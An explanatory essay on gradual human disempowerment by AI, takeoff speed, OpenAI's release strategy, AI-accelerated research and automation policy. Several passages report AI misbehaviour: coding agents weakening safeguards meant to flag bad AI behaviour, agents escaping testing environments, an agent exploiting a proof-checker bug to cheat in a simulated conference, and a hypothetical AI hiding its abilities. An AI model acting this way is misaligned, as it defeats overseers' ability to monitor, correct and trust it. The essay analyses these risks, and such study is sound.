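AI-run firms overtake human-run ones after ln(9)/*d* years. That is 110 years with a two-point gap, 22 with a ten-point gap and just over four with a fifty-point gap. A tax that cut the gap from ten points to five would delay the crossover from 22 years to 44, but only closing the gap would prevent it.

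In the mildest form of relative disempowerment, people inside the human-run firms might not notice anything wrong. If their firms' output grows 2% a year while AI-run output grows 12%, then over 40 years their firms' output more than doubles, even as its share of the total falls from 90% to 14%.

The model leaves out a lot that would affect the pace of change. Most real firms will hand some decisions to AI and keep others. A human-run firm can also convert within a year instead of slowly shrinking, which would make the change faster. Other factors could slow it. The growth gap would not stay constant, because firms growing fifty percentage points faster than their rivals would soon run short of customers, electricity or land. Laws can reserve work for people, as Utah still does with most first prescriptions, and some customers will pay extra for a human.

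The model also leaves out who owns the firms. If people own an AI-run company and buy its products, they can still influence it as owners and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to argue that owners would lose their influence too. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. The example only partly supports them, because the aristocracy's decline took more than a century and many of its members stayed rich.

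### Labor's share of income

The most common evidence that such a shift has begun is the falling share of income that goes to workers. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), the Commerce Department put pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which could be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. A different measure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers only nonfarm businesses, was 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that it was 63.9% in early 2000.

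Owners receive only part of the other half. In the second quarter of 2026, according to DiSalvo and York's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, nearly 17 cents of each dollar went to replace worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10 cents went to taxes on production, imports and corporate profits. Workers received 68.3% of what was left, compared with about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% at the peak in the 1970s.

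The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause of the fall in labor's share, which began decades ago. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalization among the reasons. DiSalvo and York find that capital's share of net income has risen from 17% to 22.6% since 2000, with the biggest jump in 2020 and 2021, before the current AI tools came out. AI may have added to the decline since then. An economist at the bank ING told S&P Global (2026) that productivity gains from AI have let many firms delay or reduce hiring. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans worked 0.2% more hours than a year earlier, and that output per hour rose 2.1%, about its average rate since 1947. If the economy were coming to need fewer people, hours would be falling and output per hour would be rising unusually fast. If the theory is right, labor's share of net income should fall well below its 1940s level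 and keep falling.

### Obedient agents and a bad result

An experiment bears on another part of the theory, the claim that the collective outcome can be bad even when each AI system works for its own user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had groups of simulated users share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline. In one arrangement, a single AI agent served everybody. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other. The experiment covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario in each arrangement.

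Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. In the setting where the computing budget was too small for everyone's jobs, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could talk and 7% if they couldn't. In larger groups, most agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In group orders and bookings, agents nearly always passed on a user's special request, but the agent that completed the purchase had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of cases.

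Fairly simple changes fixed much of this. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. For the group purchases, Paliskara and colleagues reran the cases in which separate agents had failed. When software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with about 46% when they were rerun with no changes.

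The experiment measured how well agents coordinate on short office tasks, not how much influence people have over a society. It still supports the view that aligning each agent with its user isn't enough. It also complicates one remedy that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests. But the repairs count against the idea of a drift that nobody can stop, at least where somebody is in charge of the shared system. Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own may have nobody in charge.

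### Why people may stop checking

The usual safeguard is to have people check what AI does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models why this safeguard may erode. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience. This leaves a growing set of tasks that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check. A company that deploys AI for such tasks keeps the profit, while much of the risk falls on others.

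Suppose an AI system produces 100 pieces of work a day and a team can check 50 of them, or half. If production doubles every year, it reaches 3,200 a day after five years, and the same team can check less than 2%. A fixed audit rate, such as Utah's 10%, would prevent this decline only if the number of checkers grew as fast as the work.

Catalini and colleagues expect the number of people who can check AI's work to shrink instead. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which AI takes over first. Senior staff have an incentive to turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them.

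The model is theoretical, with no measured rate of decline, and it depends on verification remaining a human job. Some verification doesn't need people, since a computer can check a formal mathematical proof more reliably than a mathematician can. Catalini and colleagues answer that AI systems checking other AI systems share the same blind spots and create false confidence. This argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a law serves the people it affects, but much less so for tasks with a definite right answer. They don't think the decline is inevitable, and they recommend liability rules that make companies pay for the harm their systems do, along with public investment in verification.

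### Accumulating harms and the missing backlash

In a related account of slow catastrophe, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive AI risks, which happen all at once, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until some event sets off a collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. None of them has to be fatal alone. If each reduced a society's ability to absorb shocks by a tenth, the five together would reduce it by about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and a financial crisis the society would once have survived might then bring it down. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a breakdown that everybody would notice, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' version, institutions might go on running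 smoothly while people lost any say in what those institutions were for.

Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in both accounts each loss leads to further losses and nothing counteracts them. He considers this a form of technological determinism that treats people as onlookers. Workers who lost their livelihoods to machines have organized and sometimes rioted. The Luddites did so in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters began smashing threshing machines in 1830. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between people whose living depends on it and people it has displaced. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would each change how AI spreads.

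His own proposal is the "social singularity", a point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. People who believe a prediction of disempowerment could then mobilize and keep it from coming true.

Balancing feedback can change the outcome of the firm model if it is strong enough. Suppose public anger leads to rules that cut the ten-point growth gap by two points for every ten percentage points of the economy that AI runs. When AI-run firms reach half of the economy, the gap is zero and their share stops rising. If the reaction is only half as strong, their share rises more slowly but never stops rising.

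Jedlička's criticism applies more to Sahoo (2026) than to Kulveit and colleagues. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* simulates governments that keep favoring visible crises over slower dangers. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. The simulation's mechanisms all strengthen one another, so safeguards delay the loss but don't prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and the taxes and oversight they propose are balancing feedback. But they say little about how conflict would develop, and mostly expect AI-equipped states to contain it.

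Jedlička offers a wider range of possible futures but doesn't forecast which will happen. He concedes that disempowerment might proceed gradually for years before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and mechanization continued. The Swing rioters had more success, since many farmers in southern England put off using threshing machines for years afterwards.

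### Whether backlash would still have force

Protest works partly by threatening to withhold something. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios needed their scripts, and would have had far less reason to settle if software could have written acceptable ones.

Oil states allow a rough test, since Kulveit and colleagues use them as their example of governments that can neglect their citizens. In 1978 the Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue and a large, well-equipped army. But the oil fields needed workers, and when they went on strike that autumn, production fell from about six million barrels a day to less than two million. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the regime fell. The street protests mattered, but so did the oil workers and soldiers, whom the state could not replace. If it had had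 automated wells and AI-run security forces, the Shah might have stayed in power.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It found oil in 1969, when it already had strong unions and a long-established democracy, and it has remained democratic. This suggests that rights and institutions can survive a large flow of money that doesn't depend on most people's work. But Norwegians have kept working and paying taxes, so the state still depends on them.

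In the firm model, the stronger backlash stopped AI-run firms at half of the economy. Lost leverage could change that result. If the backlash's force shrinks in proportion to the human-run share, the rules cut the gap by five points instead of ten when AI runs half of the economy. That is the largest cut they ever achieve, so AI-run firms keep gaining.

In reality, leverage might not decline so evenly. If ports and power grids still need a few thousand people after most other work has gone, those workers could shut down much of the economy by striking, which would give them more bargaining power than they had before. Similarly, wages in Kulveit and colleagues' simulation rise before the collapse because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. But these workers would be a small, well-paid group with little reason to strike on everyone else's behalf, and they would lose their power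 once machines could do their tasks too.

Jedlička's best reply is that people act on what they expect, so a backlash can come while they still have jobs, unions and votes that count. Some of it has already come, and he mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and the writers' strike. American workers as a whole are not yet working fewer hours, so most of them still have the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose. But it is harder to persuade enough of them to use that leverage because of a forecast. The Luddites acted when their trades were already in trouble, and people whose pay is still rising have less reason to join a strike.

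## OpenAI's gradual release strategy and the debate over takeoff speed

People respond more readily to what they have experienced than to a forecast, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release AI early. In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, the company published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It argues that the world will cope better with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems generally smarter than humans, if it arrives gradually. People would have time to try the systems, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI planned to release a series of increasingly powerful models and learn from each, so that humanity would have more than one chance to get AGI right.

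OpenAI planned to release models at first and show more restraint later. It expected the final stages of AI development to go quickly, because AI would by then be speeding up the work. It thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that the leading developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. It said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not specify what evidence would persuade it.

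In 2019, OpenAI at first published only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of deceptive or abusive text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now considers this "outsized caution" from a time when it imagined AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees because he thinks the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the gradual approach.

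A transition that people can adapt to needs small steps and enough time between them. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, pointed out that OpenAI's argument for gradual release supports releasing models only slowly. A company following it would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, followed by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, in February 2023 and GPT-4 in March. These releases avoided a single large jump but left people too little time to adapt to each model before the next.

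### The case for starting early

In a footnote to the strategy, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was to reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff. Two outsiders who don't fully accept this view tried to state it as strongly as they could in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. There are four possible combinations:

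| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | Little time to prepare beforehand, but years to study and regulate powerful systems | Little time before or during the takeoff |
| AGI late | Plenty of time before and during the takeoff | Decades to prepare, but no powerful systems to learn from |

The two writers concede that late AGI with a slow takeoff is the best of the four scenarios, but they argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, partly because of overhang. Overhang is a stock of unused resources that allows a sudden jump in capability once someone uses it. For example, if developers stop building larger models while chips keep improving, the next model they build can be far more powerful than the last.

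Alexander describes a similar worry about algorithms. If people do little research now, they leave easy improvements undiscovered. An AI somewhat smarter than people could later find them all at once and become much smarter on the same computers. If people find the improvements first, further progress depends on buying more computers, which takes time and is hard to hide.

The size of the overhang depends on what a delay covers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of it. The table shows how much more effective computing power a developer could use on the day governments ended a two-year ban on larger training runs (the long computations that produce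 new models).

| What keeps growing during the ban | Possible jump afterwards |
|---|---|
| Chip performance | 1.5² ≈ 2 times |
| Chip performance and algorithms | 4.5² ≈ 20 times |
| Chip performance, algorithms and spending | 11.25² ≈ 127 times |

Governments able to enforce a ban could also lift it in stages, so that nobody could use the accumulated resources all at once. Later in 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever similarly proposed that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Overhang is therefore a good argument against a short ban that ends abruptly, but a much weaker one against delay in general.

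The other reason for starting early was that coordination would be easier. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most said they took the risks seriously. Training took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. The two writers feared that a later start would bring in more developers, some less cautious and some Chinese.

Even if they were right about this, starting early has a price. Let *p* be how much an early start raises the probability of a slow takeoff, *s* how much a slow takeoff raises the chance of a good outcome, and *b* how much the lost years of preparation would have raised it. Starting early is better only if

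*p* × *s* > *b*

If starting early makes a slow takeoff 20 percentage points more likely, and a slow takeoff makes a good outcome 30 points more likely, then starting early makes a good outcome 6 points more likely. Waiting is better if another decade of preparation would add more than that. Nobody has measured any of these three effects.

Defenders of the strategy reply that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments usually act only once they see a problem. One reader, replying to the two writers, guesses that a six-month pause now would mean losing about three months during takeoff. If so, the pause is a mistake only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months today. Another reader thinks a month during takeoff is worth ten today. But the alignment researchers Alexander asked in 2023, who work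 on getting AI systems to do what people intend, already had enough work with existing models. More advanced models would have helped them somewhat, but they wanted time to understand the ones they had. One said that the argument for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

A third reader objects that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. This reader still favors acceleration, and imagines two equally likely worlds. In one, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhang matters a great deal, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Nearly all of this difference comes from the guess that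 acceleration makes survival ten times as likely in the second world. If it raised the chance there only from 5% to 6%, the average would be 3% under both policies.

### Preparing for a slow or a fast takeoff

The idea that people should try to slow the takeoff is older than OpenAI. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety researchers are nearsighted because they don't know what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff they could see the systems they had to make safe, which might make their work several times more valuable. The public would also notice, and concern could grow to match or exceed concern about climate change. The field might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as in all the years before.

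A slow takeoff would probably also spread power, because developers would license their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure this was good overall. Spreading power would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now and make the world less dependent on any single AI system, which might behave well only until it was strong enough to resist its makers.

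They recommended pushing for a slow takeoff while directing most of today's safety research at a fast one. One early project adds little in a slow takeoff, because thousands of people will eventually join in, but the early projects may be the only ones in a fast takeoff.

The aim of making AI understandable can conflict with the aim of avoiding a fast takeoff. An AI design modeled on the brain would be hard to understand, which is why some safety researchers opposed it. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted that such a system might also struggle to understand and improve itself, making a fast takeoff less likely. They concluded that people should perhaps prefer the more opaque design.

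Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about which takeoff to expect, and therefore about how to prepare. If Christiano is right that transformative AI will have weaker but still useful predecessors, people can test systems slightly below human level and fix what goes wrong. They should then put more effort into influencing governments and companies and worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers must have working safety methods before the first dangerous system exists, and can't develop them by trial and error.

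Yudkowsky adds that even steady progress might give little warning. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a minor paper, but the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes everything. A system with harmful goals could also hide its abilities until it was ready to act, in which case releasing its weaker predecessors would mislead people.

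Christiano replies that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. He still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. If an early technical project is worth five times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, its expected value is 5 × 1/3 ≈ 1.7 from the fast case and 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.7 from the slow one. On these numbers, someone who thinks a slow takeoff is twice as likely should still design the project for a fast one.

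### How gradual and rapid transitions compare

| | Gradual transition | Rapid transition | Argument or evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Years, if people can measure what AI can do | Months at most, perhaps days | Argument, though there is evidence that measuring is getting harder |
| Chance to correct errors | Developers can fix one model's faults before building the next | Safety methods must work the first time | Evidence for faults that people notice, argument for hidden ones |
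| Number of powerful actors | Many, because rivals have time to catch up | Possibly one | Evidence that rivals have caught up so far, argument that one would win a fast takeoff |
| Ease of coordination | More time to agree, but more parties | Fewer parties, but little time | Argument |
| Risk of complacency | High, because each harmless release makes the next seem safe | Lower once the danger is clear, but few may believe in it beforehand | Argument, with a few historical examples |

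A gradual transition gives warning only if people can tell how capable the systems are. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The evidence on correcting errors is more encouraging. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad AI behavior (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their testing environments. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and restricted internet access. Partly because of that incident, its researchers'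 contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. This is a small-scale example of what Cotton-Barratt and Ord predicted. But the failures happened during OpenAI's internal work, so a company may learn some of the most important lessons without releasing anything.

A sudden danger can make people pay attention. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because after the test it would be too late. A series of AI models offers no such obvious moment, and people may get used to each model and not notice what the newest can do. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do "immense". That counts against the gradual release strategy, which was supposed to help people understand AI. And if the theory of gradual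 disempowerment is right, a slow transition can cause serious harm without any dramatic failure to warn people.

### What early release brought about

Alexander mainly criticized OpenAI's releases for using up time that alignment researchers needed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) had moved from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but thought they were right to move the date earlier.

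One defense of racing ahead is that a careful company with, say, a two-year lead should keep going now and spend those two years on safety just before AI becomes dangerous. This works only if the lead lasts. By Alexander's account, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. Having only a small group of Western developers was supposed to make coordination easy, but that situation lasted less than two years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests.

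Rivals caught up quickly only because they were already close. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but didn't open it to the public. ChatGPT therefore probably didn't bring the underlying technology forward by many years. But it pushed Google into launching a competitor within months and showed investors how much demand there was.

Investment in new chips weakens the argument about overhang. An early start reduces the stock of unused computing power only if developers put chips to use faster than their success attracts money for more. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking investors for a chip-making project that might cost as much as $7 trillion. More chips would make it easier to jump ahead later, which the strategy was meant to prevent.

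Early release also had some of the benefits that OpenAI promised. After ChatGPT appeared, European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which they had drafted with narrower uses in mind. OpenAI lobbied against automatically classifying such models as high-risk. Without ChatGPT, voters and legislators would probably have taken longer to pay attention, though they might have had more time before the technology became powerful.

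OpenAI's plan to restrain itself later has held up less well. In 2023 it pointed to a cap on investors' returns, meant to remove the temptation to deploy something catastrophic for profit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, though its nonprofit kept formal control. OpenAI also promises in its charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who would decide whether this condition had been met, and suggested that OpenAI commit to specific triggers in advance.

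By 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was asking for the slowdown that the company had foreseen in its strategy. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Over the same holiday weekend, OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research. In November Pachocki suggested that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could help coordinate a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). This is a useful step because companies that agree to limit progress need some way to measure it, but it doesn't give them a reason to agree.

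### How much AI speeds up AI research

A fast takeoff would most likely begin with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* names an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals and expects that AI may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. OpenAI argues that it needs such systems to make enough progress on alignment. It also wants an international organization able to slow frontier development when necessary, but it is pursuing the most likely cause of a fast takeoff before such an organization exists.

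OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reports the figures below.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that the increase may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers give to agents, rather than a gain in ability. The median researcher said they would rather give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff than lose the agents.

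These figures are compatible with a fairly small overall speedup. If agents did 46% of all research work and people spent no time on that share, the other 54% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1/0.54 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. The limit is 1.3 times at 23%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, when people have little left to do. This fits both Christiano's view that mediocre self-improvement comes first and Yudkowsky's warning that a steady trend can have sudden effects.

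The calculation is crude. Researchers hand over only some of their tasks, so 46% is too high for research as a whole. But agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own assessment that "humans are still central to AI development".

According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see the use of AI in research as the beginning of a feedback loop, while others see AI as an ordinary tool in work that people still direct. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the first view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects this to squeeze so much progress into a single year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

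Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He compared the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time on benchmarks with the length it manages in companies' own work. Estimates from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data supported and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap had been growing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise found that agents struggle with open-ended projects. It calls this result tentative and acknowledges that its researchers are known for their position in this debate.

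Benchmarks probably exaggerate how close AI is to replacing researchers, but the remaining progress could still be fast, since the success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

### Brakes on progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with forces that could overcome each one.

| Brake | How it could slow progress | What could overcome it |
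|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training material | Simulations, and data that AI generates itself |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Current methods | Today's kind of neural network isn't enough | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of capable AI researchers |
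| Abstraction | AI that learns from human concepts can't form new ones | Many AI systems working together, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably grade superhuman work | Help from AI in grading, though the problem remains unsolved |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Economic pressure and rivalry between countries |

It is uncertain which obstacles will slow AI progress much. One is the rising difficulty of research. Keeping chips improving at their historic rate requires about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people took decades. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Those AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments, especially physical ones such as those needed to make better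 chips.

The evaluation problem may be harder to overcome. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. An AI system that improves itself by optimizing a flawed score might stall for the same reason. It might also become dangerous, so flawed evaluation could slow progress without making it safer.

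Only the last of the seven, a deliberate slowdown, is a form of steering. The others may give people more time, but nobody decides when they take effect or how strongly. Genewein and colleagues consider a deliberate slowdown plausible, particularly after a serious accident, but call harmonized international rules "elusive, perhaps unrealistic". They also cite coauthor Dafoe's argument that competition favors whoever adopts a powerful technology.

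Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the essay on the inevitability of full automation and has since moved to Google DeepMind, expects the constraints on AI progress to last longer than Patel does. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power until it makes something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence for such a strong feedback loop is too weak to justify more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

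His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of the explosion before 2029 above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects more gradual change than either of them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that AI will spread like other technologies unless something such as self-improvement breaks the pattern. Even then, he argues, no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

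Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both think even a 20% chance demands a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may soon need China to agree to a treaty. They differ on timing, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. If he is right about 2040, societies have more than a decade to learn from successive models, much as OpenAI hoped in 2023. If Kokotajlo is right, they have about a year before the stage at which OpenAI's strategy relied on developers to slow down together.

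## Redirecting automation by policy, and the objection that officials cannot know enough

If full automation is more than a decade away, as Erdil expects, governments have time to influence the kinds of AI that companies build and buy. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, has long argued that they should do so. In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), he complains that most discussion of AI leaves out the word "choice". Companies could build tools that let people do new things, but he thinks they mostly try to automate what people already do, and he doesn't expect the market to correct this by itself.

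### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Automation reduces the demand for workers when machines take over their tasks, which is called the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, which can raise the demand for workers because the firm can expand or its customers have money left for other things. This is called the productivity effect. Acemoglu calls an automation technology "so-so" if it displaces workers but saves too little for the productivity effect to make up for the lost work. Self-checkout machines are the usual example, since customers do the cashiers' work and the shop saves little.

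Suppose a company pays $10 million a year in wages for a set of tasks. If machines can do the tasks for $2 million, the company has $8 million for expansion, lower prices or higher pay. If the machines cost $9.5 million, it has only $500,000. The same people lose their jobs in both cases, but in the second there is hardly any new spending to create other jobs, apart from the work of making the machines.

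Even a large gain in productivity may not help workers. In a 2024 lecture, published that year in Le Grand Continent's *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make*, Acemoglu tells a joke about a factory with two employees, a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the equipment. If the factory's output doubles, so does output per worker, but the owner has no reason to hire a second man. Firms hire based on how much one more worker would add, which can be nothing even when the machines are very productive.

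On this account, new work has kept people in demand. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of technology by how they affect the value of workers' skills.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' skills |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Uncertain, because prices may fall as output rises |
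| Improves machines already in use | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Device that reads blood oxygen through the skin | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks, which need skilled installers | Rises |

They call only the last kind unambiguously good for workers. By one estimate they cite, more than six in ten Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work doesn't always go to the people who need it. Since 1980 automation has mostly taken factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work has been in professional and managerial jobs that require more education.

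Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give several reasons why firms may automate more than is good for society. One is that automation can weaken workers' bargaining power. A firm might earn 100 and pay 40 of it to skilled workers because nobody else can do their job. If machines cut the total to 95 but let the firm pay workers only 20, shareholders would get 75 instead of 60, even though the total fell. Other reasons are that the leading AI companies already know how to sell automation, and that many of their researchers regard machines that surpass people as the field's highest goal. The evidence that companies are neglecting better tools is thin, and the three economists acknowledge that it is anecdotal.

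The three economists base part of their case on AI's unreliability. A system that works alone must be right nearly every time, whereas a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes. This is true, but the argument weakens as AI improves. In Utah's acne pilot, for example, physicians check less as the software proves accurate. The economists wrote in February 2026 that AGI was distant. If Kokotajlo is right that AI will probably automate its own research in 2027, many of the tools they recommend would be useful only briefly.

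### How taxes favor machines

Governments already influence the choice between workers and machines through taxes. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective US tax rate on labor is between 25.5% and 33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of this decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

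A gap like this can lead a firm to choose the more wasteful option. Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax, and a machine that does the same job costs 115. With a 25% tax on the worker and a 5% tax on the machine, the firm pays 125 for the worker or 120.75 for the machine. It automates and saves 4.25, although the machine uses 15 more in resources. If both were taxed at the same rate, the firm would keep the worker. At the unequal rates, it prefers any machine that costs less than about 119 before tax (125/1.05). The example is simplified, because real taxes on equipment apply to the return it earns, not its whole cost.

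Whether society loses depends on what the worker does next. Another employer would also have to pay 125, so it would hire the worker only if they produced at least that much. If the worker takes such a job, society has spent 115 on a machine and freed a person to produce 125, a gain of 10. If the worker stops working instead, and values the free time at 100, society has lost 15. At that value, automation benefits society only if at least 60% of displaced workers find equally valuable jobs. If they badly want to work and value the free time at only 60, the figure is 85%.

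The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo leave out the productive things cashiers can do once they no longer run checkouts. Their model does let displaced workers move to other tasks, but these workers compete for a narrower range of tasks, which lowers wages and leads some people to stop working. The disagreement is over how many people would stop working.

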